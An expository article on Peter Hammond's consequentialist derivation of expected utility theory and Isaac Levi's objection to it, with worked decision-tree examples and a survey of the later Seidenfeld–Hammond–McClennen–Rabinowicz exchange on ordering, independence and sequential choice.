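# Levi's objection to Hammond's consequentialist derivation of expected utility

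## What did Hammond prove, and from which assumptions?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how a person should choose when the results of an act are uncertain. The person assigns each possible consequence y a number v(y), its utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of p(y)·v(y) over all the consequences, where p(y) is the probability that the act yields y. The person should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

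Expected utility theory follows from a few axioms about preference, two of which are in dispute. In "Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility" (1988), the economist Peter Hammond derived both disputed axioms from assumptions about how someone who cares only about consequences behaves over a series of choices. The philosopher Isaac Levi replied in "Consequentialism and Sequential Choice" (1991) that a person can value acts purely by their consequences and still reject the assumption on which most of Hammond's proof depends.

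The two disputed axioms are ordering and independence. Ordering requires preferences to be complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if an agent who weakly prefers a to b (prefers a or finds them equally good), and weakly prefers b to c, also weakly prefers a to c. Independence requires that an agent weakly prefer lottery p to lottery q exactly when the agent weakly prefers a mixture of p with a third lottery r to a mixture of q with r in the same proportions. The idea is that r is common to both mixtures and so should not affect the comparison.

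Independence has more opponents, because ordinary choices often violate it. Many people prefer $3,000 for sure to a 0.8 chance of $4,000, but prefer a 0.20 chance of $4,000 to a 0.25 chance of $3,000. The second pair of options is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so switching violates independence. The French economist Maurice Allais described violations of this general kind in 1953. Hammond accepts in *Rationality in Economics* (1997) that experimenters have found many systematic violations since, but he is asking whether people ought to choose this way.

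Hammond was dissatisfied with the older defences of transitivity, the best known of which is the money pump. An agent who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a will pay a little for each swap, end up with the original item, and keep paying to go round again. Hammond objects that the sums the agent is willing to pay may shrink as the money runs out, so that the losses stay small. The argument also concerns only pairs, and leaves open why preferences between pairs should settle a choice among ten things. Hammond's stated aim in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1991) is instead to prove that conduct must reveal a preference ordering, without assuming that there is one.

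### Two ways to draw one problem

A decision tree, or extensive form, shows a problem as a succession of choice points and chance events that end in consequences. Hammond uses the case of a potential addict, a teenager wondering whether to start smoking:

```
start --+-- decline ------------------> c  (never smoke)
        |
        +-- begin ---- later --+------> b  (smoke, then stop)
                               |
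                               +------> a  (smoke for life)
```

In the normal form of the same problem, the agent makes a single choice at the start among three complete plans: decline, begin and stop, or begin and carry on.

Suppose the teenager initially ranks b first, c second and a last, but smoking changes the teenager's tastes, so that he or she later prefers a to b. An agent who could commit to a plan at the start would begin smoking, then stop, and get b. An agent who chooses one step at a time begins with the same intention but fails to stop, and gets a. An agent who foresees this failure never begins, and gets c. The same three consequences were available in each case, but the result depended on whether the agent chose a plan or a series of moves.

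Hammond holds that a sound theory of choice does not allow this. He takes the idea from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, who held that it makes no difference whether players move turn by turn or give an umpire a full strategy at the start.

### The norm and the three axioms

Hammond starts with a behaviour norm, a rule that specifies at least one acceptable move at every choice point of every decision tree, and possibly several, as when the agent is indifferent. The definition does not use the concept of preference.

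Any tree T then has a feasible set and a choice set. The feasible set F(T) contains every probability distribution over consequences that some complete plan would produce. One calculates it by working backwards from the ends of the branches, each of which has a single consequence. At a choice point, one takes the union of the feasible sets for the available moves. At a chance event, one forms each member of the set by taking a feasible distribution from each branch and mixing them in proportion to the branches' probabilities. The choice set contains only the distributions that acceptable conduct can produce. One calculates it the same way, but includes only the acceptable moves at each choice point.

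Hammond places three axioms on the norm. The first, unrestricted domain, requires the norm to cover every finite tree one could build from the given consequences, including purely hypothetical trees. He argues that a theory without this axiom would give no guidance on some problems that might arise. The axiom also lets him construct whatever tree a proof requires.

The next assumption is consistency in subtrees. If the part of a tree that begins at some choice point is treated as a separate problem, the acceptable moves must be the same as they were in the larger tree. Hammond calls this "almost tautological", since an agent who has reached a choice point faces only what lies ahead. If an earlier resolution still matters, he would include whether the agent keeps it in the consequences. The axiom is weaker than its name suggests, because it does not require agents to follow their plans. Even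 a teenager who intends to quit smoking but later continues satisfies it, since the teenager smokes at the later point whether one considers the whole tree or only the part that remains.

Hammond's consequentialist axiom is much stronger. It requires any two trees with the same feasible set to have the same choice set, whatever their shape. Hammond points out that this goes further than judging acts by their consequences, because it also makes the tree's structure irrelevant unless that structure changes what the agent can get. Levi objects to this addition. Given the axiom, we can ignore the trees and use a choice function C, which maps any menu F of feasible results to the set C(F) of acceptable ones.

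Later writers divide these assumptions differently. In *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*, Hammond and Horst Zank apply one consequentialist hypothesis to subtrees as well as whole trees, and derive from it dynamic consistency, separability (choosing at a later point as if the problem had begun there) and the reduction of sequential choice.

### From the axioms to an ordering

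Let F be any finite menu and G a subset of it. In a two-stage tree, the agent first either chooses a member of F outside G, which ends the process, or moves on to a second choice point where all of G is available. The feasible set of this tree is F, so by the consequentialist axiom its choice set is C(F).

Now suppose that something in G, call it x, belongs to C(F). The agent can get x only by moving on and then picking it, so moving on must be an acceptable first move. At the second choice point, consistency in subtrees applies: the acceptable moves are those that the norm would accept if the choice from G were the whole problem, and those moves lead to C(G). So the members of G that acceptable conduct can produce in the tree are the members of C(G). They are also the members of G that belong to C(F), since C(F) is the choice set of the tree. Therefore

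C(G) = C(F) ∩ G, whenever C(F) and G have a member in common.

If the agent loses some options but keeps at least one acceptable one, the remaining acceptable options stay acceptable and no others become acceptable. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that a condition of this kind characterizes choice by a ranking, and Hammond used Arrow's result in his first proof of the theorem, which he gave in 1977 for choice without risk. The version in *Rationality in Economics* takes G to be a pair and derives the ranking directly.

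Let a R b mean that a is acceptable from the menu {a, b}. To show that R is transitive, suppose a R b and b R c. At least one option on the menu {a, b, c} is acceptable under the norm.

- If it accepts a, then by the displayed condition a is still acceptable when only a and c remain, so a R c.
- If it accepts b, then what is acceptable from {a, b} must match what is acceptable from the full menu. Since a R b, the norm accepts a from the full menu too, and the previous case applies.
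- If it accepts c, the same reasoning with b R c shows that it accepts b, which leads back to a.

So a R c in every case. A similar argument shows that C(F) always consists of the members of F that stand in R to all the others, which means the agent chooses as if from a ranking.

Completeness needs no two-stage tree, only the stipulation that the norm is never empty. For any a and b, the norm must accept at least one of them from the menu {a, b}, so either a R b or b R a. Hammond's defence of the stipulation goes back to Arrow's remark that one cannot abstain from deciding, because doing nothing, if possible, is one of the options. That is right about conduct, but it is less clear that it applies to the deliberation beforehand. An agent who cannot compare a with b may find either acceptable, and the pair then counts as a tie under R. In an August 2026 discussion of *Consequentialist Foundations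 for Expected Utility* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that the theorem shows only that an observer can represent behaviour as complete, not that a deliberating agent should have complete preferences.

The theorem still constrains such an agent, but through transitivity. Hammond illustrates the difficulty with a society of two people that ranks one state of affairs above another only when both people do. Both prefer a to c and b to d, but they disagree about every other pair. Choosing from all four states at once, the society accepts a and b. Now suppose a first move leads either to a choice between a and d or to a choice between b and c. If the society moves to the choice between a and d, b is no longer available, and the two people disagree about a and d. The shape of the tree has therefore made d acceptable, although both people prefer b. In terms of R, d ties with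 a and a ties with b, yet b beats d, which violates transitivity.

### From the axioms to independence

To derive independence, Hammond adds chance events to decision trees. For example, a tree might open with a chance event that gives the agent nothing with probability 0.75 and, with probability 0.25, a choice between $3,000 for sure and a 0.8 chance of $4,000. Planning to take the sure sum if the choice arises gives a 0.25 chance of $3,000. Planning to gamble gives a 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 chance of $4,000. These two lotteries are the feasible set.

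A single-stage problem in which the agent picks between a 0.25 chance of $3,000 and a 0.20 chance of $4,000 has the same feasible set as the tree. By the consequentialist axiom, the same lotteries are therefore acceptable in both.

The other half of the proof uses consistency in subtrees. At the choice point inside the tree, the agent must choose as they would if offered $3,000 or the 0.8 chance of $4,000 with no chance event beforehand. An agent who would take the $3,000 from that offer must also take it inside the tree. The only acceptable result of the tree is then the 0.25 chance of $3,000, and the agent must pick that lottery in the single choice too. An agent who would take the 0.8 chance of $4,000 must pick the 0.20 chance of $4,000 in the single choice, and an indifferent agent must be indifferent in both the tree and the single choice. This rules out the common combination of choosing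 the sure $3,000 and the 0.20 chance of $4,000.

If we replace the $3,000 with p, the gamble with q, getting nothing with r, and the probability 0.25 with α, the same steps give Hammond's general condition: p R q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r R αq + (1 − α)r. Consistency in subtrees connects the outright offer with the choice inside the tree, and the consequentialist axiom connects the tree with the single choice. Anyone who wants to defend the popular pattern has to reject one of these connections.

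Hammond also describes what can happen to an agent who keeps the pattern and enters the decision tree without thinking ahead. Suppose the agent may first accept some other lottery, perhaps a 0.20 chance of $3,900, which the agent ranks below a 0.20 chance of $4,000 and above a 0.25 chance of $3,000. The agent turns it down, intending to gamble on the $4,000 later. But if that choice comes up, the agent abandons the plan, like the teenager who meant to stop, and takes the sure $3,000. From the start, this amounts to a 0.25 chance of $3,000, which the agent ranked lowest of the three lotteries.

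The probability α must be positive. If it were zero, both mixtures would be r, so the agent would be indifferent between them, and independence would then imply the absurd result that the agent is indifferent between any p and any q. Hammond avoids this by pruning every branch that has probability zero. He also mentions two other remedies, requiring consistency only in subtrees that the agent has a positive chance of reaching or allowing infinitesimal probabilities.

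Conversely, for any ordering that satisfies independence, some norm meets all three axioms and reveals that ordering. So the axioms don't determine which of these orderings the agent has, and Hammond grants that someone who maximizes a very unreasonable ordering still counts as consequentialist.

### Continuity and subjective probability

Ordering and independence do not quite yield expected utility. Hammond gives a counterexample with three consequences, y1, y2 and y3. The agent always prefers the lottery with the higher chance of y1, and looks at the chance of y2 only to break ties. This lexicographic ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence because mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one shrinks the differences between them without reversing any.

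No utility function fits the agent's preferences. Suppose one lottery gives y1 with probability 0.5 + ε and y3 otherwise, and a second gives y1 or y2 on the toss of a fair coin. The agent prefers the first lottery for every positive ε. But if a utility function v ranks y2 above y3, the first lottery's expected utility minus the second's is ε(v(y1) − v(y3)) − 0.5(v(y2) − v(y3)). This is negative when ε is small enough, so the second lottery then has the higher expected utility.

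Hammond's fourth axiom, continuity, excludes such agents. It concerns a series of trees that differ only in the probabilities at their chance events, where those probabilities approach positive limits. If a move is acceptable in every tree in the series, it must also be acceptable in the limit. The lexicographic agent violates this axiom because it finds the lottery with the extra chance of y1 acceptable for every positive ε but unacceptable at ε = 0. Given continuity, a theorem that Herstein and Milnor proved in 1953 completes the derivation by showing that the agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function v, which is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. This axiom is minor compared with the other three, and the dispute with Levi does not depend on it.

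All of this assumes known probabilities. Hammond also allows points in a tree where an uncertain state of the world is revealed and no probability is given. The same style of proof then yields Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which is related to independence. It says that if two acts have the same results in some states, the choice between them should depend only on the remaining states.

That is still not enough to give the agent subjective probabilities, as Hammond shows with a two-state example. Suppose the consequences a, b and c contribute 2, 0 and −1 to an act's value in the first state, and 1, 0 and −2 in the second. The agent prefers a in the first state and b in the second to the reverse, as if the first state were likelier. But the agent also prefers c in the first state and b in the second to the reverse, as if the second were likelier. Hammond rules out such cases, and recovers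 the probabilities, by further assuming that the agent ranks lotteries in the same way whichever state obtains.

### The 2022 restatement

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, rebuilt the argument around regret, and he regards the result as an advance on the 1988 paper. By regret he means recognizing a mistake, not disappointment at bad luck. He borrows an example from Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to have a radio installed, bringing the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems small until he realizes that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. If he had ordered the radio, he could have known in advance that he was making a mistake.

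The new theory starts from preferences between pairs of options, with one preference relation for each possible event. Hammond calls this family of relations "prerational" if some rule of behaviour, covering all finite decision trees, makes acceptable conduct from any point onwards lead to exactly those feasible results that the agent would have no reason to regret. He proves that a family is prerational if and only if each relation is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, and the family as a whole satisfies a strict form of the sure-thing principle.

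The most visible change is that consistency in subtrees is no longer a separate axiom. Hammond lets agents revise their plans at every step and defines actual behaviour at a choice point as the move that the agent's current plan prescribes there, so consistency of behaviour follows from the definition. This is a tidier way to handle an assumption he had always considered close to a tautology.

Much else is unchanged from the 1988 paper, and Hammond adapts the main proofs directly from it. The domain is still every finite tree, and chance events still have strictly positive probabilities. Every menu must have at least one option free of regret, so completeness again comes from stipulating that the set of acceptable options is never empty. Continuity is still a separate requirement, since an agent who minimizes the chance of the worst consequence, and considers the chance of the best only to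 break ties, can be prerational without maximizing any expected utility. The definition of prerationality still includes the consequentialist axiom, because which results are regrettable depends only on the feasible set. Two trees with the same feasible set must therefore lead to the same acceptable results.

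## Why does Levi say that valuing consequences does not support Hammond's axiom?

Hammond's 1988 paper opens with the "almost unquestioned hypothesis" that people should value acts by their consequences, which Levi quotes at the start of *Consequentialism and Sequential Choice*. Levi thinks a rational agent can accept this hypothesis (weak consequentialism) and still reject Hammond's consequentialist axiom, because someone who chooses in stages does not have the same options as someone who chooses once.

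### What the agent can choose now

Levi's first figure is a tree with two stages:

```
start --+-- A ---- later --+---> 1
        |                  +---> 2
        |
        +-- B ---- later --+---> 3
                           +---> 4
```

Option A is certain to lead to a choice between 1 and 2, and option B to a choice between 3 and 4. In the normal form of the problem, the agent picks one of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the start.

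Suppose the agent likes 1 best. In the normal form, the agent can take it. At the start of the tree, the most the agent can do is choose A, which rules out 3 and 4 and leaves the rest to a later decision. Intending to pick 1 does not change this, since the agent will still be free to pick 2 later. The agent could get 1 immediately only with a way to commit, such as giving someone else binding instructions, and that would add a branch to the tree. In *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) similarly write that one could argue that choosing a complete plan at the start suits a sequential problem only if the agent gets no chance to change course.

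Hammond does not dispute any of this. He complains that theorists usually reduce decision problems to their normal form, although "real decision problems offer the chance to change one's mind in future". In his view, a sound theory should give the same results for the original problem and its normal form. Levi concludes instead that they are different problems, which a rational agent may treat differently.

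### Choosing and predicting

Levi's reason is his long-defended thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. While agents are deciding among options, they should not assign probabilities to which option they will take. Levi (2007) writes in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that his 1991 chapter used this thesis to reject the common assumption that the extensive and normal forms are equivalent. He credits Hammond with an elegant argument that a formal version of this assumption commits rational agents to a complete ordering of their options.

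Levi argues for the thesis using a bet. Suppose an agent can do a or b and prefers a. Someone offers a bet that pays S units of utility if the agent does a, and nothing otherwise. Because the agent controls the outcome, they should be willing to pay any price up to S and then do a. Probability is usually measured as the highest price an agent would pay for a bet, divided by what the bet pays. By that measure, the agent is certain of doing a. But if the agent is certain of not doing b, then b is no longer an option. Only the best options remain, so a rule for picking the best has nothing to exclude. Levi accepts that this is coherent, but he gives up the probabilities agents assign to their own options because keeping them would make every principle of rational choice empty.

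The ban applies only to the choice at hand. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz reports in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), citing the 1991 chapter, that Levi lets agents assign probabilities to options they will face later. So at the start of the tree, an agent is allowed to think it 70% likely that they would pick 1 after choosing A. But an agent choosing among all four results at once is not allowed to assign a probability to any of them.

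One can reconstruct Levi's case against Hammond using Savage's theory, which Hammond cites in support of his opening hypothesis. Savage treats an act as a function from states of the world to consequences, and assigns probabilities to states but not to acts. Levi observes that the same proposition may describe an act in one problem and a state in another. "The agent picks 1" describes an act in the normal form and at the later choice point. At the start of the tree, it describes a state, which the agent can predict but cannot yet bring about. Option A is then a function that yields 1 if the agent will pick 1, and 2 if the agent will pick 2. Weak consequentialism requires only that the agent value A by these consequences and their probabilities. It does not follow that the agent must end up with the same results as in a single choice among all four, which involves no such prediction.

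Rabinowicz rejects the betting argument because an agent who doubts that they will do *a* may be willing to do *a* and buy the bet as a package, but not to buy the bet on its own. Levi replies that if the package really is an option, there is no room for this doubt. Rabinowicz also points out an awkward consequence for sequential choice. The agent may start with good evidence about what they will pick later and still have it when the later choice arrives, yet Levi requires them to drop the probability they based on it. Rabinowicz suggests on Levi's behalf that people might keep the probability as a belief but set it aside when choosing.

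The case against Hammond requires only part of the thesis, namely that an agent at the start of the tree cannot yet settle whether they will end up with 1 or 2. This is plausible even if people can predict their present choices. But this premise does not refute Hammond's axiom on its own. Agents who maximize expected utility, and know they will keep doing so, can predict that they will pick the best result on whichever branch they take, so they do equally well in both forms. To resist the axiom, Levi needs a rational agent who is not like this.

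### Acting on unresolved values

Hammond notes that even most critics of expected utility accept ordering, and lists Levi among the few exceptions. Levi's alternative is E-admissibility, which Seidenfeld defines in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* for an agent with a set of probability functions and a set of utility functions. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility on the menu for at least one pair of functions, one from each set. If each set has only one member, this is ordinary expected utility maximization.

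For example, suppose an agent's probabilities for rain tomorrow range from 0.3 to 0.7. One bet pays 10 units of utility if it rains, another pays 10 if it stays dry, and each pays nothing otherwise. The agent can also have 4 units for sure. The sure 4 is E-admissible in a choice against either bet alone, because some probability in the agent's range gives that bet an expected utility of only 3. The sure 4 is not E-admissible when all three options are available, because one bet or the other has an expected utility of at least 5 whatever the probability of rain.

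If the sure amount rises to 6, both options are still E-admissible in every pairwise choice. But the sure amount is now E-admissible on the full menu too, because it beats both bets if the probability of rain is 0.5. So, as Seidenfeld stresses, the agent's choices between pairs do not determine what the agent may choose from a larger menu. A preference ordering, by contrast, consists only of comparisons between pairs.

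When several options are E-admissible, Levi lets the agent choose among them by their security, for example by comparing their worst results. A cautious agent would then take the sure 6. The sure 4 also has a better worst result than either bet, but the agent cannot choose it because it is not E-admissible.

Levi allows a rational agent to have more than one utility function. Seidenfeld explains that Levi distinguishes imprecision from indeterminacy. Imprecise agents are committed to a single probability or utility function but can't state it exactly. Indeterminate agents have no such commitment. Levi does not consider this a failing, so having more than one utility function need not mean that an agent is still working out what they want.

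Levi applies the same standard of rationality to an individual with conflicting values as to a group whose members have different values. Two people who must act together may not be able to agree on a single utility function, and Seidenfeld notes that known results rule out any satisfactory way of combining their probabilities and utilities into a single probability function and utility function while preserving what they agree on. Levi instead represents the group by both members' functions and the mixtures of them. Similarly, he holds that two inquirers who disagree but respect each other's opinions can retreat to a position that leaves the question open, and then look for evidence together. With values, however, people often have to act before they have settled the question. Requiring completeness would then make them adopt a ranking anyway, and so treat an open question as settled.

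### An example in which the axiom fails

The following example is an illustration and does not come from Levi. A student is torn between music and medicine. A is a place at a conservatory, A+ is the same place with a small grant, and B is a place at medical school. The student has two utility functions and has not resolved the conflict between them:

| | A+ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical values | 11 | 10 | 0 |
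| Medical values | 1 | 0 | 10 |

If A, A+ and B are all available, A+ is best by the musical values and B is best by the medical values, so both are E-admissible. A is not, because A+ is better by 1 on both functions and therefore on every weighted average of them, which Levi also includes. If only A and B are available, both are E-admissible.

This violates Arrow's condition. B is acceptable on the full menu and A is not, so B should be the only acceptable option when A+ is removed, but A becomes acceptable too.

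Now suppose the conservatory offers the grant only to students who accept early:

```
start --+-- accept early --------------> A+
        |
        +-- wait ------ later --+------> A
                                |
                                +------> B
```

Let q be the probability the student assigns to choosing the conservatory later if they wait. By the musical values, waiting is worth 10q, which is always less than the 11 from accepting early. By the medical values, waiting is worth 10(1 − q), and accepting early is worth 1. So waiting is E-admissible exactly when 10(1 − q) ≥ 1, that is, when q is at most 0.9. If the student has a range of values for q, waiting is E-admissible as long as some value in the range is at most 0.9.

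Suppose q is 0.5 and the student waits. At the later choice point, A and B are both E-admissible, and the student may choose the conservatory. A student who does so ends up with A, although A+ was available at the start and is better by both sets of values.

Hammond's axiom of consistency in subtrees holds here, because after waiting, the student may choose A or B, exactly as if that choice had been the whole problem. But his consequentialist axiom fails for every value of q. The tree and the single choice both offer A+, A and B, but all three are acceptable results of the tree, while only A+ and B are acceptable in the single choice. If q is above 0.9, waiting is not E-admissible and the only acceptable result of the tree is A+, which still does not match the single choice.

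The student could satisfy the consequentialist axiom by choosing a complete plan at the start and following it. The E-admissible plans are to accept early, or to wait and then choose medicine. A student who follows the second plan must turn down A at the later choice point, even though A would be acceptable if the choice between A and B were the whole problem. That violates consistency in subtrees. Huntley and Troffaes show that consistency fails in some trees whenever an agent selects plans by a rule that, like E-admissibility, does not amount to a complete ranking. So someone who uses Levi's rule has to give up one of Hammond's two axioms. Levi's view of control is a reason to give up the consequentialist one, since a student who has waited has only A and B to choose from. McClennen's resolute choice, which requires agents to carry out their plans, violates the other.

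The student is in a better position than Hammond's potential addict, who plans to quit smoking but later prefers to continue. Huntley and Troffaes note that E-admissibility still allows backward induction, which solves a decision tree from its last choices to its first. Any plan that is acceptable at the start therefore remains acceptable at every later point it leads to, so a student who waits in order to study medicine can still study it. But the student may now also choose A, which was not part of any acceptable plan.

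### What counts as a consequence?

Hammond's standard reply to anyone who thinks that something other than consequences matters is to count that thing as a consequence. He used it against the economist Amartya Sen, who had argued that judging acts by their consequences leaves something out, however broadly one describes the consequences. Hammond answers that one can always describe them more broadly. He concedes that this can turn consequentialism into a tautology. He also accepts that consequentialism has content only once we have fixed what counts as a consequence, and he would rather people argued about that question.

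If having to make a later choice counts as a consequence, then going to the conservatory after choosing it over medical school is a different consequence from going there straight away. The tree and the single choice no longer have the same feasible set, so the axiom does not apply to them, and the student complies with it. But Hammond's proof of ordering needs a two-stage tree and a single choice with the same consequences, and no such pair exists under this description. His unrestricted domain does not include such a pair, because it covers only "logically possible" trees, and a tree with one choice point cannot end in a consequence that includes having made a second choice.

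Suppose instead that making a later choice does not count as part of a consequence. The axiom now applies to the student, who violates it while caring only about consequences. A is worth 10 by the musical values and 0 by the medical values, however the student gets it. The shape of the tree matters because it affects what the student can decide now and has to predict. Hammond therefore needs more than weak consequentialism to condemn the student.

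The notion of a consequence doesn't determine how consequences should be described. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (2026) allows them to include events that never happen. In one example, you are having a tense discussion with a friend, Barbara, and can stay, leave calmly, or leave and slam the door. If you stay, Barbara will either shout at you or not. You might want to slam the door only if she would have shouted. If consequences include only what actually happens, there are four, and you are not a consequentialist, because you care about what Barbara would have done if you had stayed. If we distinguish each way of leaving according to what she would have done, there are six, and you are a consequentialist. By that standard, "A, with B available" also counts as a consequence.

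The paper also finds a gap like the one between weak consequentialism and Hammond's axiom. Game theorists usually assign a utility to each way a game can end. This implies that players rank strategies only by the probabilities of their consequences, but the reverse is not always true. The paper's counterexample is a three-player game in which players do not always observe earlier moves. But the result does not bear directly on Levi's case, because the players in this framework have complete and transitive preferences and rank whole strategies, as in the normal form.

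Hammond's better answer is to leave the later choice out of the consequences and defend the axiom by what happens to the student. A student who ends up with A when they could have had A+ has lost a grant that they valued on either of their utility functions, and they could have seen the danger from the start. Levi's side can reply that neither move was a mistake at the time. Waiting was the best option by the medical values, given what the student expected to do later, and the grant was no longer available by the time the student chose A. Hammond thinks a rational agent's moves, taken together, must also never lead to a result the agent would have rejected at the outset. He may be right, but one can value acts by their consequences without accepting this requirement.

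## Is it safer to give up ordering than independence?

The student who waits and then picks the conservatory loses a grant that has some value on either utility function. If giving up ordering leads to results like this, an opponent of expected utility might prefer to keep ordering and give up independence. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, argued that theories which keep ordering but drop independence become incoherent in sequential choice, while Levi's theory does not. The paper was part of an exchange in the journal *Economics and Philosophy*, in which Hammond replied defending both axioms and the philosopher Edward McClennen replied defending dropping independence.

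### A swap that changes the first move

Seidenfeld targets sophisticated agents, who predict their later choices and take them into account when choosing now. Because they foresee changes of mind, they never plan to gamble on $4,000 only to take the sure $3,000 instead. Seidenfeld therefore needed a problem that arises even for agents with this foresight.

Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, illustrates the argument with a tree of his own and prizes from Allais. Call a 10/11 chance of $5 million "the gamble". The agent prefers $1 million for sure to the gamble, but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The tree also includes a fee too small to affect these preferences:

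```
start --+-- up ---- chance --+-- 0.89 --> nothing
        |                    |
        |                    +-- 0.11 --> choose $1 million
        |                                 or the gamble
        |
        +-- down -- chance --+-- 0.89 --> nothing, minus fee
                             |
                             +-- 0.11 --> choose the gamble, minus fee,

or nothing, minus fee
```

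If the agent goes up and gets to choose, they will take the sure million, so going up amounts to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the agent goes down and gets to choose, they will gamble. Since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10, going down amounts to a 10% chance of $5 million, minus the fee. The agent prefers the second prospect, so they go down.

Suppose we now replace the gamble on the lower branch with a sum of money that the agent finds exactly as good. The sum must be less than $1 million, because the agent prefers a sure million to the gamble. Rabinowicz suggests $600,000 or $700,000, so we can use $650,000. The agent would still take this over nothing, but going down now gives an 11% chance of $650,000, minus the fee. That is worse than an 11% chance of $1 million, so the agent goes up.

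The agent has changed their first move because we swapped one later option for another that they find equally good. This violates what Rabinowicz calls dynamic substitution, the condition that a plan stays acceptable if we replace one of its moves with another that the agent finds equally good. Seidenfeld considers the violation incoherent and blames it on the failure of independence. If the agent satisfied independence, the gamble and the $650,000 would remain equally good when mixed with the same chance of nothing.

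In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) describe Seidenfeld's "sequential incoherence" by its results. The agent makes a series of choices that yields a lottery they initially ranked below something a different series would have guaranteed. The agent in the original tree does this too, since going up and then gambling would give the same 10% chance of $5 million without the fee. But on this description Levi's theory also allows incoherence, because the student can end up with A when accepting early would have secured A+, so Seidenfeld needs the swap to separate the two kinds of theory.

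### Why Levi's theory passes

An agent can make the popular choices under Levi's theory. Suppose the agent has two utility functions, both of which assign 0 to nothing and 1 to $5 million. One assigns 0.95 to $1 million and the other 0.85. The gamble, a 10/11 chance of $5 million, is worth about 0.91 on both. The sure million is therefore best on the first function and the gamble on the second, so both are E-admissible. The 11% chance of $1 million and the 10% chance of $5 million are both E-admissible too, because multiplying every chance of winning by 0.11 reverses neither comparison. The agent may therefore choose the sure million in one problem and the 10% chance of $5 million in the other, although each utility function satisfies independence.

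If two options have the same expected utility on every function, swapping them at a later choice point changes no expected utility in the tree, as long as the agent's predictions about later choices stay the same. The same moves are therefore E-admissible before and after the swap.

The test is also easier for this agent to pass. Any sum equal in value to the gamble is less than $1 million on the first function and more than $1 million on the second. No sum equals the gamble on both, so the swap in Rabinowicz's example is impossible. An agent with incomplete preferences is indifferent between fewer options, so a condition about indifference restricts them less.

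Giving up ordering does not by itself make a rule safe. The *Editors' Note* to the exchange makes clear that Seidenfeld defended only "one specific proposal", Levi's. *Interval dominance*, another rule that gives up completeness, excludes an option only if its highest expected utility is below another option's lowest. *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (2011) shows that backward induction works for E-admissibility but fails for interval dominance. Backward induction also fails for a rule that keeps ordering and ranks each option by its lowest expected utility.

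### The replies and the rejoinder

In *Orderly Decision Theory*, Hammond (1988) opposed any weakening of expected utility theory. His consequentialist axiom rules out both of Seidenfeld's rivals. In a single choice among all the lotteries in Rabinowicz's tree, the agent would take the 10% chance of $5 million without the fee, but in the tree they pay the fee. The student may end up with A in the tree but not in a single choice. For Hammond, therefore, passing Seidenfeld's test is no defence of Levi's theory.

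In *Ordering and Independence*, McClennen (1988) objected that dynamic substitution begs the question. Someone who rejects independence already holds that swapping equally good prizes can make a lottery better or worse. The agent in the example prefers an 11% chance of the gamble to an 11% chance of $650,000, although the two are equally good to them when offered outright. If swaps after chance events can matter to this agent, it is unclear why swaps at choice points should not.

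In *Rejoinder*, Seidenfeld (1988) tried to derive dynamic substitution from assumptions that a sophisticated agent should accept. He assumed that the agent's preferences are stable, that a single ordering determines which plans are acceptable, and that a plan is feasible if backward induction permits its later moves.

Suppose two plans differ only at one later choice point, where the first selects the gamble and the second selects the $650,000. A third option, available at the start, is worse than either plan. The gamble and the $650,000 are equally good, so both are acceptable at the later point. Since the plans are otherwise identical, Seidenfeld infers that both plans are acceptable at the start and the third option is not. A single ordering that makes both plans acceptable on the same menu must rank them equally. Indifference is transitive in an ordering, so the plans remain equally good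 after further swaps of this kind. Equally good plans are acceptable in the same problems, which gives dynamic substitution.

### What happens at a tie?

Rabinowicz objects to the step from the later choice point to the start, which depends on what the agent expects to do when two later moves are equally good. Suppose going up gives the agent a 0.11 chance of choosing between the gamble and $650,000, and going down gives nothing. There are three ways to treat the tie:

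- The agent might carry out any plan they have no reason to abandon. Both plans are then feasible, but planning to gamble gives a 10% chance of $5 million, which the agent prefers to an 11% chance of $650,000. Only the plan to gamble is acceptable at the start, so Seidenfeld's inference fails.
- The agent might think each move equally likely. They can then decide to go up, but cannot count on carrying out either complete plan. Neither plan is feasible, so neither is acceptable, and the inference fails again.
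- A plan might count as feasible if the agent *might* carry it out. Starting either plan then gives a 5% chance of $5 million and a 5.5% chance of $650,000, so both are acceptable. But if we remove the gamble from the later menu, the plan to take the money gives only an 11% chance of $650,000. The value of a plan now depends on which other plans are available, so the agent has no reason to rank plans by a single ordering, as the rest of the proof requires.

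Seidenfeld (2000) replied in *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility* with the example of an agent who finds lotteries a and b equally good but prefers an even chance of f or b to an even chance of f or a. He used tiebreak rules, which settle what the agent picks from equally good options, to show that this agent cannot remain indifferent between a and b at every choice point when backward induction applies. He complained that Rabinowicz had neglected the assumption of stable preferences. Rabinowicz (2000) responded in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* by clarifying what stability means.

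The agent in Rabinowicz's example is stable in one sense, because they find the gamble and the $650,000 equally good as outright offers both before and after the chance event. But before the event they would rather plan to gamble than plan to take the money, and afterwards they are indifferent between the two. If stability also rules out this difference, it comes close to assuming independence, and McClennen's objection applies again. Seidenfeld again answered with acts that take effect only if a particular event occurs. He argued that when independence fails, two such acts can both be admissible in a sequential problem even though the agent strictly prefers one. This argument also assumes that stability connects present preferences between such acts with later preferences between their results.

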